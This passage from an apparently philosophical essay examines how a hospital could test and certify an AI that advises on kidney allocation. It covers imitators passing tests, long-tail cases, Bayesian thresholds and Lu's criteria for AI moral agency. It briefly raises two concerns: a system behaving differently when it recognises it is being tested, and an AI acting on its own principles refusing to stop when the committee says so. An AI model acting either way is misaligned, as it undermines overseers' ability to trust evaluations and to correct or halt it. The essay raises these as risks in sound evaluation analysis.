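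Failing a test doesn't prove incompetence either. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies Chomsky's distinction to machines that classify images. Such machines sometimes make mistakes no person would, but superficial limits may be keeping them from showing what they know. Firestone recommends "species-fair" comparisons, which put people and machines under similar constraints. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the example of a child who fails a test of what other people believe because she doesn't understand the wording. They also note that people in experiments often get instructions and practice rounds, while models get neither.

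Defenders of testing can reply that we judge people on similar evidence. When the hospital appoints a surgeon to the committee, it relies on interviews, references and what colleagues have seen her do. Nobody examines her brain to check whether she responds to moral reasons or has only learned to sound as if she does. We may also overestimate ourselves. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. If the order of the files sways surgeons too, a hospital applies a double standard when it requires only the AI to be completely unaffected by that order.

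But we have long experience of people, whose brains are similar, and we know that those who can explain a concept can usually apply it. If the surgeon explains clearly why urgency matters, we therefore expect her to recognise urgency in the next patient. The same inference is unsafe for a machine, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in an interview discussed in Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that correctly defined a rhyme scheme and then failed to apply it, in ways that no person who could define it would. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) adds that psychologists calibrate their tests on human populations, and that the scores may not mean the same thing outside those populations.

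This counter-reply is right about the evidence, but it doesn't show that machines lack competence. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours. Because an AI's architecture differs from ours, the hospital can't use what it knows about people to fill the gaps in its evidence about the AI. It has to test abilities it would take for granted in a surgeon, such as being able to use a reason as well as state it. Evidence from inside the model would help, but van Duijn and colleagues find little evidence of how internal states cause behaviour in LLMs, and almost none for LLMs working as agents.

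### Cases the test left out

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a moral benchmark would fail even if everyone agreed on the answers, because the world contains more rare situations than any dataset can include. They call this the long tail problem. It is more serious in medicine than in a game like chess, because an AI's mistake with an unfamiliar patient could be fatal.

Suppose a complication arises in one kidney decision in a thousand. The chance that 50 test cases include it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. If the hospital makes 300 decisions a year, the chance that it comes up within five years is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%. There may also be many such complications. If there were a hundred, each equally rare and never occurring together, one decision in ten would involve one of them.

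Good performance on ordinary cases can hide serious errors. van Duijn and colleagues describe models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan, which predicted the next turn almost perfectly. When researchers introduced detours that were possible but unlikely, performance collapsed, and the street map implied by the predictions was full of streets that couldn't exist. In the same research, a model of the board game Othello passed similar checks after training on random games but not after training on championship games, probably because good players reach only a small share of the possible positions. Real kidney files, like sensible taxi routes, cover only a small share of the possible cases, so a test that used only past files could miss the same kind of error. Staff should also write some very strange files for the test.

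A system may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues hold that proof of moral competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". This is plausible, but the hospital must infer competence from the same limited set of cases, so it still needs evidence about unusual ones.

A more modest reply is that the AI doesn't need to handle every rare case if it can recognise one and refer it to people. LaCroix and Luccioni complained in 2022 that existing classification systems had no way to answer "I don't know". An LLM can give that answer, but it may still miss some rare cases. The hospital would therefore have to keep checking its work after it had passed the test.

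### How much a pass should change our minds

How much these doubts matter depends on how often an imitator would pass. Suppose, as a simplification, that every AI the hospital might buy is either competent or an imitator. Before the test, the hospital thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a particular AI is competent. Competent systems pass 95% of the time. Write C for competent and I for imitator. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the AI is competent after it passes is

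P(C | pass) = P(pass | C) P(C) / [P(pass | C) P(C) + P(pass | I) P(I)]

If half of all imitators pass, the probability that an AI that passes is not an imitator is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.40), or 0.32, so the AI is still probably an imitator. If only 5% of imitators pass, the probability is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or 0.83.

| Share of imitators that pass | Probability of competence after a pass | Probability of competence after a failure |
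|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.01 |

If every imitator were as good as Block's machine, imitators would pass at least as often as competent systems, and a pass would give the hospital no evidence that a system was competent. The designs in the previous section are meant to lower the share of imitators that pass.

Repeating a test helps only if imitators pass by luck. If each imitator has an independent, even chance of passing each attempt, five passes raise the probability that a system is competent to 0.86. If instead half the imitators have learned a trick that always works and the other half never pass, five passes leave the probability at 0.28. This is slightly lower than the 0.32 after one pass, because a competent system would occasionally fail, while imitators that know the trick never would. Five different tests would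 be better than one test repeated five times, provided that no single trick works on all of them.

The hospital would also have to estimate the pass rates. For imitators, it could train one model only to predict past committees' verdicts and another only to write persuasive justifications, then put both through the test. This would show how well those imitators do, but a better one might appear next year. The 95% pass rate for competent AIs is harder to estimate, since nobody has an AI already known to be competent. Testers might have to use thoughtful people instead, which would raise the problems of comparing people with machines.

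The starting probability is largely a matter of judgement. With the stricter test, which 5% of imitators pass, a sceptic who began at 0.02 would end at 0.28, while an optimist who began at 0.5 would end at 0.95. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result. More evidence would bring them closer together, but only if it were evidence that imitators seldom produce.

### Who sets the threshold?

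Even if everyone agreed on 0.83, they might disagree about whether it was high enough. Let a be the harm of giving the role to an imitator and b the harm of turning away a competent AI. If p is the probability that the AI is competent, giving it the role has the lower expected harm when

(1 − p)a < pb, which is the same as p > a / (a + b)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the hospital should accept any AI whose probability of competence is above 0.5, so 0.83 is enough. If giving the role to an imitator is nine times as bad as the other mistake, the AI needs more than 0.9 and falls short. The test result is the same in both cases, so whether the AI qualifies depends on a moral question about how bad it is to let an imitator influence who gets a kidney, compared with going without good advice.

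Testers also have to choose what counts as competence. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that benchmarks define it differently and so reach different conclusions about what models can do. If moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, then current LLMs don't have it, as Freire and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital that wants a list of considerations might not need its AI to have any of the three. When two AIs make the same number of mistakes, someone also has to decide whether overlooking a possible donor is worse than giving too much weight to waiting time.

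Better measurement cannot remove these choices. The same is true of a driving test, where examiners can count a learner's mistakes but somebody has to decide how many to allow, and people still find driving tests useful. The hospital should therefore make its choice openly, before it sees the results, and through people with the authority to make it.

A developer shouldn't choose the threshold alone. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that customers may prefer a driverless car that always protects its passengers, which gives the manufacturer a reason to build one even if the car ought to swerve. A company that sells AI systems to hospitals has a similar reason to favour an easy test. LaCroix and Luccioni also recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics", because people are then more likely to ask whose values they are. That question is worth asking about a threshold, but answering it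 isn't enough. A hospital could say openly that its threshold reflects its shareholders' values, and patients would still have good reason to object.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, following Rawls, argue that who counts as a person in politics shouldn't depend on doctrines that reasonable citizens could reject, such as a particular theory of the mind. By the same reasoning, a public hospital shouldn't require an AI to be conscious, or to accept utilitarianism, before letting it give advice. It could require the AI to report facts accurately and to disregard race, since people with very different outlooks can accept those requirements. People would still disagree about how many errors to tolerate, and the hospital would have to settle that through a procedure that patients could challenge.

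### Lu's threshold

Lu proposes a threshold for a different purpose, which is to say when an AI has an ethics of its own and doesn't merely follow one that its designers gave it. The AI must have three capacities that work together:

- **Moral reasoning:** it can work out which principles it should follow, as well as apply principles supplied by others.
- **Moral intentionality:** it intends to do what is right according to those principles.
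- **Moral reflection:** it can examine its own principles and revise them when it finds inconsistencies.

Lu describes these as capacities, not processes. An AI could have them without human-like feelings or consciousness, just as a system could count as generally intelligent based on the tasks it can perform, regardless of how it performs them. Lu leaves open whether moral responsibility would require more than these capacities.

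If the threshold concerns capacities alone, then a test of what an AI can do is the right kind of evidence. But Lu doesn't apply the threshold consistently. Lu says that current LLMs can't reason morally because they produce their apparent judgements by predicting the next token and can't derive their own principles. Token prediction is a process, and knowing that a model works this way doesn't tell us what it can do. If an LLM ever did derive a sound moral principle, it would do so by predicting tokens too. Testers should find out whether current models can derive and revise principles, for instance by giving a model two plausible rules that conflict in a new case and seeing how it changes them.

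Lu's comparison with board games has a similar difficulty. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions and evaluating them with rules that people had designed. AlphaGo and its successors found new Go strategies, which professional players then studied and adopted, and Lu credits AlphaGo with insight for this reason. Yet Lu also argues that a military drone which learns to spare medics through rewards and punishments isn't reflecting morally, because it has only learned to earn points. AlphaGo learned in a similar way, by trying to win. The difference may be that winning at Go is an independent check on whether a strategy is good, while a moral reward only records what the designers approve of. If so, Lu's comparison depends on a kind of ground truth that ethics lacks. Whether people adopt a system's moral advice can't replace that check, since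 people also followed AdviceAI after it had recommended potted plants.

Lu considers the objection that a perfect mimic could appear to have all three capacities. Lu replies that scientists don't have to rule out every imaginable mimic, and that we may attribute real capacities to an AI if they are the simplest explanation of its sustained and novel moral behaviour. This is a good answer to Block's machine, which nobody could build. It is less convincing against a system that predicts what people would say. Developers do train LLMs to predict text, so prediction is a plausible explanation of their behaviour and sometimes the simpler one. Testers would have to find behaviour that prediction doesn't explain well.

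The hospital shouldn't adopt Lu's threshold as it stands, and Lu doesn't suggest that it should. An AI that lists considerations doesn't need intentions of its own. Meeting the threshold could make an AI less suitable for controlling the allocation, because an AI in that role has to stop when the committee tells it to, and one that acted on principles it had worked out for itself might refuse.

### Is it easier to rule competence out?

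In the table, a pass raises the hospital's probability that the system is competent from 0.2 to between 0.32 and 0.96, depending on how many imitators pass. A failure lowers it to 0.01 or 0.02, however many imitators pass. This suggests that tests can rule out competence more easily than they can establish it.

The result depends on competent systems almost always passing. Suppose the test has a confusing format, so that competent systems pass only 60% of the time, while half of the imitators still pass. A failure then lowers the probability that the system is competent only from 0.2 to 0.17, which illustrates Firestone's point.

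The cause of a failure may not matter much to the hospital, though. If an AI favours the wrong patient whenever the files are scanned pages, the hospital shouldn't use it with scanned pages, even if the AI is otherwise capable of good moral reasoning. Tests can therefore show that an AI is unfit for a particular job more easily than they can show that it lacks moral competence. A single failure is seldom enough to reject the AI, because people also make mistakes, but a clear pattern of failures on cases like the hospital's own is sufficient reason not to use it.

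### Certifying an AI for one role

The hospital could certify an AI for a single role, since fitness for one job is easier to test than general moral competence. How far this avoids the objections depends on the role.

An AI that reports public opinion avoids most of these problems. Surveys provide the ground truth, and staff can check every new report against them, so it matters little which reports the test includes. Staff still have to decide how much error to accept, but that question is manageable.

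The main risk with an AI that supplies considerations is that it will leave some out, and the hospital can measure how often it does. Suppose staff read 200 old files in full and identify the facts that any reasonable committee would have wanted to know, such as a relative's offer to donate. They find that the original committees missed at least one such fact in 20 files, and that the AI did so in 5 files. This shows that the AI overlooked such facts less often than the committees did, on files like these, but not that it understands why the facts matter. If committee members will also make their own lists, the more important number is how often they and the AI miss the same fact.

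Such a certificate should state the model version, the kind of case and the AI's role, and it should expire. A new version might behave differently, and new treatments could change which facts matter. The hospital would also have to ensure that the committee used the AI only in the certified role. If members began asking the AI which patient it preferred, they could not use the omission rate to judge whether to follow its answer.

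Certification is less useful for an AI that recommends a patient or makes the decision. Staff could certify that the AI reports the facts accurately, ignores race and file order, and gives reasons that support its verdict, but not that it weighs urgency correctly against years of life. Restricting the AI to kidney cases would make its cases more alike and its test more representative, but every difficult case would still require that disputed judgement.
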